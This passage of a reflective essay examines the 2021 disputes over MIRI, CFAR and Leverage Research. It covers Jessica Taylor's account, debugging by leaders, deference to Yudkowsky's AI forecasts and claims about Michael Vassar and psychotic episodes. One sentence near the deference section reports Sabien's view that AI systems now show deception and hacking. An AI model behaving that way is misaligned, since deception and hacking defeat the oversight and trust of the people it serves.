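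Soares replied that this was his best concrete idea at the time, and that he was not very confident in it. He thought a concrete plan was useful even if nobody expected it to work. When he said "we" must do something, he meant humanity, and he wanted every team building advanced AI to think about how to end the danger. Taylor accepted the clarification and linked to it. She said she had not meant to suggest that the plan was fixed or that MIRI had to be in charge.

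This weakens the parallel with Leverage, though staff at both places discussed a small group gaining extraordinary power. Yudkowsky had also described MIRI's thinking in a public article, so outsiders could at least read it and object.

The rarity narrative is a closer match. Taylor and her colleagues hoped to work out a formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge before the rest of the world built human-level AI, which leaders thought would probably happen in less than twenty years. They believed they could do it because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. Several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. She never heard anyone rank him above Kant, but guessed that many would have. Aella, a friend of Curzi's, complained that this guess invited readers to equate Yudkowsky with Anders, whom a Leverage supervisor had actually ranked above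 Kant.

Taylor doesn't reject rarity narratives altogether, and admits to having one about her own work. Anyone who solves a very hard problem has done something rare, and it would be odd to give up on the problem for that reason. She worries that such a belief could lead a group to stop learning from outsiders, revolve around a few people, and pressure everyone to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their ability. In her own case, she kept noticing how other people fell short, until making AI safe seemed to be uniquely her job.

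Duncan Sabien, who worked full time at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, had seen the same attitude there. He remembered arguing with a colleague who credited Bay Area rationalists with a startling share, perhaps 1% or 10%, of the world's capacity to get things done. The argument was cordial, but Sabien thought his secure position might have protected him from pressure that a junior colleague would have felt.

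### Debugging by people in charge

Taylor said that MIRI and CFAR had the same hierarchy in debugging as Leverage. Salamon did much of the debugging, and a friend of Taylor's remarked that she ended up debugging you in every conversation. Someone with a reputation for psychological skill could call another person "defensive" but would not accept the same diagnosis in return. Taylor had also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with talks about staff conflicts that could end in someone leaving. She thought most of the techniques were good and had learned a lot from them.

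Some of Taylor's evidence looked weaker after her colleagues replied. She had once asked a CFAR instructor whether the goal was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, and he had said yes. The instructor turned out to be Sabien, who did not remember this and supposed he had meant something like "happy, effective, capable, and sane". Taylor replied that she had not meant Musk literally either. Salamon added that some people at CFAR did want to help a few others become that capable, but that staff usually accepted those who did not want to change much.

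A commenter using the name PhoenixFriend gave a much harsher account of CFAR, in which junior staff could hardly avoid debugging by Salamon and other leaders, while the leaders could avoid it themselves. PhoenixFriend alleged that Salamon sometimes spoke of "implanting an engine of desperation" in people. CFAR also required staff to take part in circling, a group exercise in which people talk openly about what they feel towards one another. According to PhoenixFriend, these practices together made it hard for junior employees to keep any mental privacy.

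Sabien replied that he could recall fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues in three years, all at the colleagues' request, and that he had never felt unable to escape debugging. But the claim about junior staff did not surprise him, and he thought it had "the ring of truth". He had direct evidence about circling. When CFAR added several new employees to a group that had built up trust over time, he boycotted the sessions for months, until someone told him he had to come back because it was part of the job.

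Sabien rejected other claims outright. PhoenixFriend said that leaders cast colleagues as characters in fairy tales and used the stories to control them, which Sabien said sounded like something from a tabloid. PhoenixFriend also said that long-serving staff grew alienated from family and outside friends, but Sabien said his own outside friendships had grown stronger. He also saw little likeness between Leverage's charting and CFAR's goal factoring, in which people list what they want from a plan and look for other ways to get each thing.

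The two accounts of deference to Salamon are partly compatible. PhoenixFriend described strong social pressure to accept her judgement if she still disagreed after hearing a colleague's reasons. Sabien felt no such pressure and had often seen her try to stop people from anchoring on her opinions. But he had noticed that an idea for a class flourished if she found it interesting and was harder to advance if she didn't. He attributed this to colleagues freely following her lead, though for a junior employee whose idea she found dull, the effect may have been much the same as that of social pressure.

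Salamon agreed that there had been "serious problems" with debugging, though she said she might estimate its frequency differently. In another comment, which *Occupational Infohazards* quotes, she wrote that she had not said things she believed false, but had chosen what to say more manipulatively than she let on and had "hoarded information to have more control of people". This admission is the strongest evidence for Taylor's general complaint about CFAR, because Salamon had the most to lose by making it.

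Salamon's concessions did not equate CFAR with Leverage. She said that she had first drafted a reply to PhoenixFriend that stressed their agreement, and that a colleague found it misleading because it played down her disagreements. Before Taylor's post appeared, another commenter had discussed with Salamon how the two organizations compared in how often superiors debugged subordinates and how oppressive it was. The commenter reported that Salamon had agreed CFAR was about ten times better than what Curzi described at Leverage.

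### Witnesses from different years and circles

Sabien urged people not to talk about "MIRI/CFAR" as though it were one thing. Even within CFAR, he said, spending a hundred hours with some colleagues would do a person no harm, but if the person spent that time with a few others, including Salamon, he would want them to have support available in case they needed it. Employees who spent their time with different people could honestly give opposite accounts of the same office in the same year.

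Sabien's disagreement is stronger evidence against some of PhoenixFriend's claims than others. He should have noticed if debugging was nearly unavoidable for everyone, since CFAR never had more than about eleven staff, but he could easily have missed a leader putting heavy pressure on one junior employee in private. Another commenter suggested that people might behave better around a colleague they expect to disapprove. Sabien replied that this had happened to him before, with a man in the community who never seriously misbehaved in front of him. Others who had seen the misbehaviour assumed Sabien already knew, so they never told him. His general scepticism makes his confirmation of some claims, such as compulsory circling, stronger evidence.

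Taylor's account is more reliable on what happened to her than on what other people intended. Sabien, who had a non-technical job at MIRI by the time of the December post, complained that Taylor kept presenting her interpretations as facts. For example, Taylor wrote that a Google employee had told her a rumour that researchers at MIRI's predecessor once discussed assassinating people close to building dangerous AI. She had never heard such a discussion herself, but Sabien pointed out that she was soon writing as if the discussions had certainly taken place. In October she had described her fear that a MIRI executive might kill her as a cognitive error. In December she argued that a prudent person in her position might have imagined the same thing, then told Soares in the comments that her sense of the threat had been "pretty wrong".

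Taylor also corrected the post repeatedly as people replied, and Soares came to agree with her on at least one matter. In 2017 she had told him that a MIRI blog post about OpenAI was misleading. He defended it then, but in 2021 he wrote that he had been wrong to publish anything less than fully candid under MIRI's name, and credited her with seeing this early.

### Comparing the harm

One commenter had worked for both CFAR and MIRI, though never as core staff, and had interviewed for a job at Leverage and tried charting there. This person was very confident that the psychological harm at Leverage was more widespread than at CFAR or MIRI, and different in kind. The judgement carries weight because few people knew all three places, but the commenter vouched only for the period since mid-2017, when Taylor left MIRI. Habryka, who had talked to many people about Leverage that week, agreed that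 it was far more secretive and paranoid than anywhere else in the community. He had never heard of anyone at MIRI or CFAR cutting a colleague off from friends for fear of contagious mental objects.

Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one respect, because its members could talk fairly openly about strange mental influences. People around MIRI and CFAR who raised the subject risked being called crazy, and some of them were hospitalized. But she only assumed that nobody at Leverage had been hospitalized, and hospital stays are a poor way to compare the groups because one may have been slower to call a doctor. Openness about such influences also led colleagues at Leverage to shun one another.

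The evidence supports a narrower claim than Taylor's original one. MIRI and CFAR shared some of Leverage's practices, including secrecy about research, a belief that people like them were rare, and debugging by people with power. But nobody has shown that these practices harmed as large a share of staff as badly as they did at Leverage.

Responsibility for the damage is also harder to assign than at Leverage. MIRI is responsible for its secrecy policy, and CFAR for making staff attend circles. Neither employed everyone who argued with Taylor about timelines, and her breakdown came after she had left MIRI. Friends looked after her at home for about a week when it began, before she went to hospital. They were confused and sometimes made things worse, but she later thought they had done better than most people would have.

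Taylor turned down a job at Google and took a pay cut to work at MIRI on a problem she thought more important, and she does not regret it. She did some of her best research there, met many of her friends through MIRI and the community around it, and believes the job was good for her career. In a later comment, she said she had really liked both organisations in 2015 and 2016 and that things went bad in 2017, though she acknowledged that her own disillusionment might make the change look bigger than it was.

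## The arguments about deference, personal influence and open discussion

When Jessica Taylor doubted that human-level AI would come soon, someone in the community told her that she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Meta-rationality here means judging how far to trust one's own reasoning and other people's. The remark contains an argument about deference, though it didn't help in working out when AI would arrive.

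### Disagreeing with a better reasoner

The argument has three premises: Yudkowsky expected human-level AI soon, he was better than Taylor at judging whose reasoning to trust, and when two people disagree, one should believe the better judge. Taylor could then keep her opinion only by claiming to be the better judge herself, which she called "a massive claim of my own specialness".

The last premise is the weak one. Someone can reason better in general and still be less reliable on a particular question, and forecasting AI in 2017 depended partly on knowledge of machine learning, which Taylor had studied. She also didn't have to be more reliable than Yudkowsky to be right. Suppose one forecaster gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, another gets 70%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the weaker forecaster is right 37% of the time. It therefore makes sense to lean towards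 the stronger forecaster's answer, but the weaker one has little reason to stop forecasting.

Like Yudkowsky, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR were moving towards short timelines. Agreement among capable people is normally strong evidence, but its strength depends on whether they judged independently. Suppose a newcomer gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three people then tell her they believe it, and each opinion, taken alone, is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they looked into it separately, she multiplies her odds by 3 for each person and gets 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three are repeating one such opinion, she should multiply only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. She hears the same thing in both cases, so she has to ask how each of them came to believe it.

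Taylor's account gives some reason to suspect that people were repeating one researcher's view. The "short timelines bug" that people joked about in 2017 apparently came from one prominent researcher. She also recalled someone who noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. That was sensible if he could foresee where the evidence was going. But if his estimates were shrinking because more of his friends had talked to the same researcher, he was only anticipating more repetition of that researcher's view. Anyone who had checked the researcher's arguments did add some evidence by agreeing, though Taylor doesn't say how many people had.

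Yudkowsky would probably have disliked the remark. Taylor added a note to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* saying that he would "aggressively disagree" with its method, and his writing supports her. He has argued against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should seldom trust their own reasoning over the judgement of those who seem better qualified. He could hardly have held that view himself, since he was worrying about AI long before most experts were. His arguments don't rule out deference to him, though, since people can defer to a leader who tells them not to.

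### "Downvoting" Yudkowsky

Michael Vassar, a former head of the organisation that became MIRI, used to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of other people's thinking, including that of MIRI and CFAR leaders. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon said he was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were, and that without a single leader in their heads telling them what to do, people would suffer from akrasia, a failure to act on their own best judgement.

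Years later, Salamon said she had worried about bias because Vassar was prompting downvotes but not upvotes. Taylor reported this but wrote that Salamon's main concern had seemed to be coordination, judging by what she said at the time.

The concern about bias is fair, because someone who hears only about a colleague's faults will underrate him. The remedy is to mention his merits too. By the same reasoning, Salamon should have worried about anyone who only praised Yudkowsky. The argument from coordination is worse, because it would protect a leader's standing whether or not he deserved it. Groups sometimes need one person to decide, but members can carry out a decision they privately think is a mistake.

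People could also defer to Salamon without any pressure from her. A colleague who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020 disputed much of PhoenixFriend's harsh account and said he could easily avoid debugging sessions with her. But he thought he had been too willing to defer to her early on, and might have made big changes in direction at her suggestion without fully understanding why. He said they would both now call this bad, but that it had not harmed him much and that young people are often like this with role models. He was defending CFAR, so he had little reason to exaggerate his deference.

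### How much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. It alarmed many readers, though it contained few substantial arguments. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took this as a sign that people were reacting to the mere fact that Yudkowsky held this view. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he urged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject.

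Garfinkel's evidence was a list of old predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that could improve itself. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples. They show that Yudkowsky had been very confident and wrong about similar questions before, but not how often he is right.

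Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been better than almost anyone at picking those ideas. As evidence, he pointed out that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is good evidence only if they moved because they had examined the arguments, since people who deferred to Yudkowsky were only repeating his opinion.

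Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker does not necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. The same objection applies to the remark to Taylor. In later comments on the post, Garfinkel added that someone may be early to an idea because they accepted it before the evidence justified it, and may then be too attached to it to judge it well. He still thought pioneers deserved some extra weight, other things being equal.

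Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, pointed out that some decisions depend heavily on the probability that AI will kill everyone. If it is 99.99%, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If it is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value.

Ngo's answer was to correct for overconfidence before deferring. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the key claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% sure. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then gives it 30% of the weight and his own view the rest. The result is about 20%, so listening to Yudkowsky roughly doubles the value of funding his work. Ngo thought a factor of two was small, given the other uncertainties in such decisions. His method is reasonable, but it requires choosing a discount and a weight, and a newcomer who could choose them well would already know a lot about AI and about Yudkowsky.

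Ngo also explained how double counting can spread. Some people state the estimate they reached by their own reasoning, while others state one they have already adjusted towards the views of people they respect. If people share only adjusted estimates, they end up deferring to others who are themselves deferring, so it would help to state both estimates.

Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its main conclusion, because he had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without weighing them against his long experience of the subject. He stood by the charge of overconfidence. More recently, Sabien has argued that AI systems now show deception, hacking and other behaviour that MIRI predicted for years. Those predictions belong in the record as much as the failed dates do, though they are stronger evidence that Yudkowsky saw the right problems than that extinction is nearly certain.

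Taylor also suggested that anyone tempted to defer to a "Great Thinker" check that person's public work against what other sources teach, and follow the citations to see where the ideas came from.

### Alexander's explanation of the breakdowns

Scott Alexander argued in a comment on Taylor's October post that she was blaming the wrong people for the psychotic breaks. He wrote that most of the people affected, and maybe all, had been involved with Vassar's circle or with what he considered a splinter group. In his account, the circle simply found its members among people who knew MIRI and CFAR.

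Alexander said the circle believed that ordinary society is thoroughly corrupt and that people must free themselves from it through difficult conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs. He alleged that Vassar made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and persuaded them to take drugs, and that the circle discouraged people who became psychotic from seeking treatment. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased. Vassar denied the charge, and Alexander later amended his comment.

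Some of the people concerned also corrected him. One commenter thought one of the breaks was probably his own, and said Vassar had nothing to do with causing it. Vassar had occasionally recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, but he had always refused. He suspected that any link between Vassar and mental illness came largely from the people Vassar chose to talk to. Vassar had told him that he looked for people high in "psychoticism", a trait in Hans Eysenck's theory of personality associated with nonconformity and impulsiveness. Other commenters had looked into a different case and found no sign that drugs were involved.

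PhoenixFriend claimed that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR in some capacity had psychotic episodes without having listened to Vassar's ideas about corruption. The colleague who had admitted deferring to Salamon did not know who these people were and knew of no such episodes among CFAR's staff.

If Vassar did seek out people who were already at risk, his acquaintances would have more breakdowns than average even if he did them no harm. But any advice he gave to take psychedelics would then be more dangerous, because it would reach the people most likely to react badly.

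Alexander and Taylor also disagreed about what someone in her condition needed. He thought people at MIRI were right to respond with concern instead of telling her that demons were real. She replied that people had to talk about such influences to make sense of what was happening, and that she had been very afraid at the time of being hospitalised against her will. A friend can listen to someone's fear of demons and help them find a doctor without agreeing that demons exist.

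Salamon had tried to organise help for people in crisis. In a discussion on Lopez's page, she wrote that she had spent more than 200 hours on psychosis but mostly stopped around 2018, partly because Vassar seemed to have declared a war of ideas on her and she did not know how to handle it. If she is right, people in crisis got less help because of the quarrel.

### Taylor's dilemma

Taylor thought the case against Vassar was uncomfortably close to what people found so absurd at Leverage. Commenters were congratulating rationalists for not shunning one another over harmful mental objects, while many in the same thread wanted to separate Vassar from his friends because of his influence on their minds. Either conversation rarely has that much power, in which case the charge against Vassar fails, or it can, in which case Leverage's worry was not absurd and people around MIRI were wrong to treat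 the idea as crazy.

Alexander agreed that this was awkward. He wanted to assume that people can reason their way out of a bad situation, but anyone who uses the word "cult" already accepts that this sometimes fails. Another commenter suggested that influence may vary greatly between people, so it might be silly to worry about 99.99% of them but reasonable to worry about the other 0.01%. Someone replied that there must then be a reason those few are different, and that people should try to find it.

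Commenters offered some ordinary explanations. One recalled that people in Vassar's circle often talked about how bad involuntary commitment was, so anyone who became psychotic already distrusted psychiatrists and whoever might call one. Another thought the damage came from Vassar's ideas, because many of his listeners had built their identities around effective altruism or AI safety, and he argued persuasively that both were failing.

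If these accounts are right, a person with no mysterious power can badly harm someone vulnerable just by talking to them, and Taylor's dilemma is weaker than it looks. An investigator can ask witnesses what Vassar said about psychiatrists, whereas nobody at Leverage could check who was passing on mental objects. But Taylor was right that it is unfair to cut people off from their friends because of an influence nobody can describe.

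The argument resumed in April 2026, when a LessWrong user called plex published *Evil is bad actually*, which accused Vassar of causing mental health crises over many years. Several readers asked what he had actually done. One pointed out that if he sought out people who were already in crisis, their later troubles would be hard to interpret. Another had met him at a party in 2025 and found him neither insightful nor manipulative. A different commenter wrote that Vassar picks his targets carefully and avoids people with strong mental boundaries. That may be true, but it could be used to explain away any harmless meeting with him.

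The most useful comment came from someone who had lived for a few months with another person plex criticised. The commenter found the experience "somewhat mentally destabilizing", and said it had not helped that people described this person as a dangerous cult leader who could distort reality. With that idea in mind, even inane jokes could stick in one's head. The commenter preferred to talk about plain things, such as the person's abrasiveness.

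Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, has kept Vassar off the guest list for its own events since about 2021. A host can reasonably do that on much weaker evidence than it would take to show that he caused a psychosis.

### Weak evidence, votes and fear

In November 2021, Duncan Sabien complained in *Speaking of Stag Hunts* about how LessWrong users were discussing Leverage and MIRI. In game theory, a stag hunt is a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Sabien thought good discussion needed the same cooperation. He objected that users rewarded people for presenting inferences as observations, claiming to know what others were thinking, and admitting mistakes much more quietly than they had made them.

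One of Sabien's examples was a popular comment about Geoff Anders. The commenter had met Anders at a CFAR workshop in 2012, had an overwhelming impression that Anders wanted to be a cult leader, and had warned people about him ever since. Sabien rewrote the comment to keep the impression but add how many minutes of conversation it was based on and how often the commenter's similar judgements had been right. The commenter mostly accepted the rewrite, but he thought readers should give extra weight to someone who had suffered socially for an earlier warning that proved correct and was now suffering socially again.

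He guessed that many people upvoted the comment out of relief that somebody else had seen what they saw. Another reader thought short comments get more votes because people finish reading them. People could have voted for either reason without knowing anything about Anders, so treating a hundred votes as a hundred witnesses is the same mistake the newcomer makes in counting one repeated opinion three times.

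That December, LessWrong's moderators tested a new voting system on Taylor's second post. Users voted separately on a comment's overall merit and on whether they agreed with it. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, one reader worried that the moderators were singling the post out for its content. The moderators replied that they had asked Taylor first and that threads like hers tended to go badly under the old system.

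A commenter on Sabien's post called the affair "drama" that would make little difference to AI safety. Another reader objected to the word, arguing that a community needs to find out what happened in its organisations and hold them accountable. Sabien answered that hurting people is bad whether or not it slows down research, though he did not want anyone's suffering to override accuracy.

His standard is hardest to meet for the people with most to fear, because a witness who says when a conversation took place and how long it lasted may reveal their identity. BayAreaHuman wrote that friends had warned them to consider retaliation before posting, and that they had heard several stories of harm but did not want to be the first to make them public. They also worried that explaining such precautions would spread more paranoia. Another commenter had many bad experiences with Leverage that he had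 never written up. He said that both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism had made legal threats against people around him, and he feared getting someone into trouble. Taylor also said that executives had discouraged her from revealing anything that might damage the reputation of MIRI or CFAR.

Readers who want to hear from frightened people will have to put up with some vague and anonymous reports. They can treat these as a reason to look for documents or named witnesses, and wait for better evidence before condemning anyone. Even an anonymous writer can usually say whether they saw something themselves or heard about it from a friend, which would address one of Sabien's main complaints.

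### Taylor's case for sociology

Taylor suggested that people in such communities spend more time on sociology, including anthropology and history, and less on psychology. Observers can agree more easily on what happened in someone's life, or on who knows whom, than on what is going on in someone's mind. She also wanted people to study the conditions that produce cult-like groups rather than single out a few culprits, though she thought they must be free to name people who are still doing harm.

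This approach would suit the dispute over Vassar. An investigator could list everyone in the circle around MIRI and CFAR in 2017 and record where they worked, how much time they spent with Vassar, whether they took psychedelics and whether they later had a breakdown. The list would have to include people who stayed well, whom Alexander and Taylor hardly discussed. If breakdowns were no more common among Vassar's friends than among the rest, Alexander's explanation would be much less plausible. If they were more common, the investigator would still need to know who had been unwell before meeting him. But the community is so small that even a list without names could reveal people's medical histories, and many would understandably refuse to take part.

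Taylor's approach would be easier to apply to debugging. Staff could write down who debugs whom, and who controls whose salary or housing, without asking anyone about their state of mind. They would then see who could not easily refuse a session, though not whether a particular session did harm.
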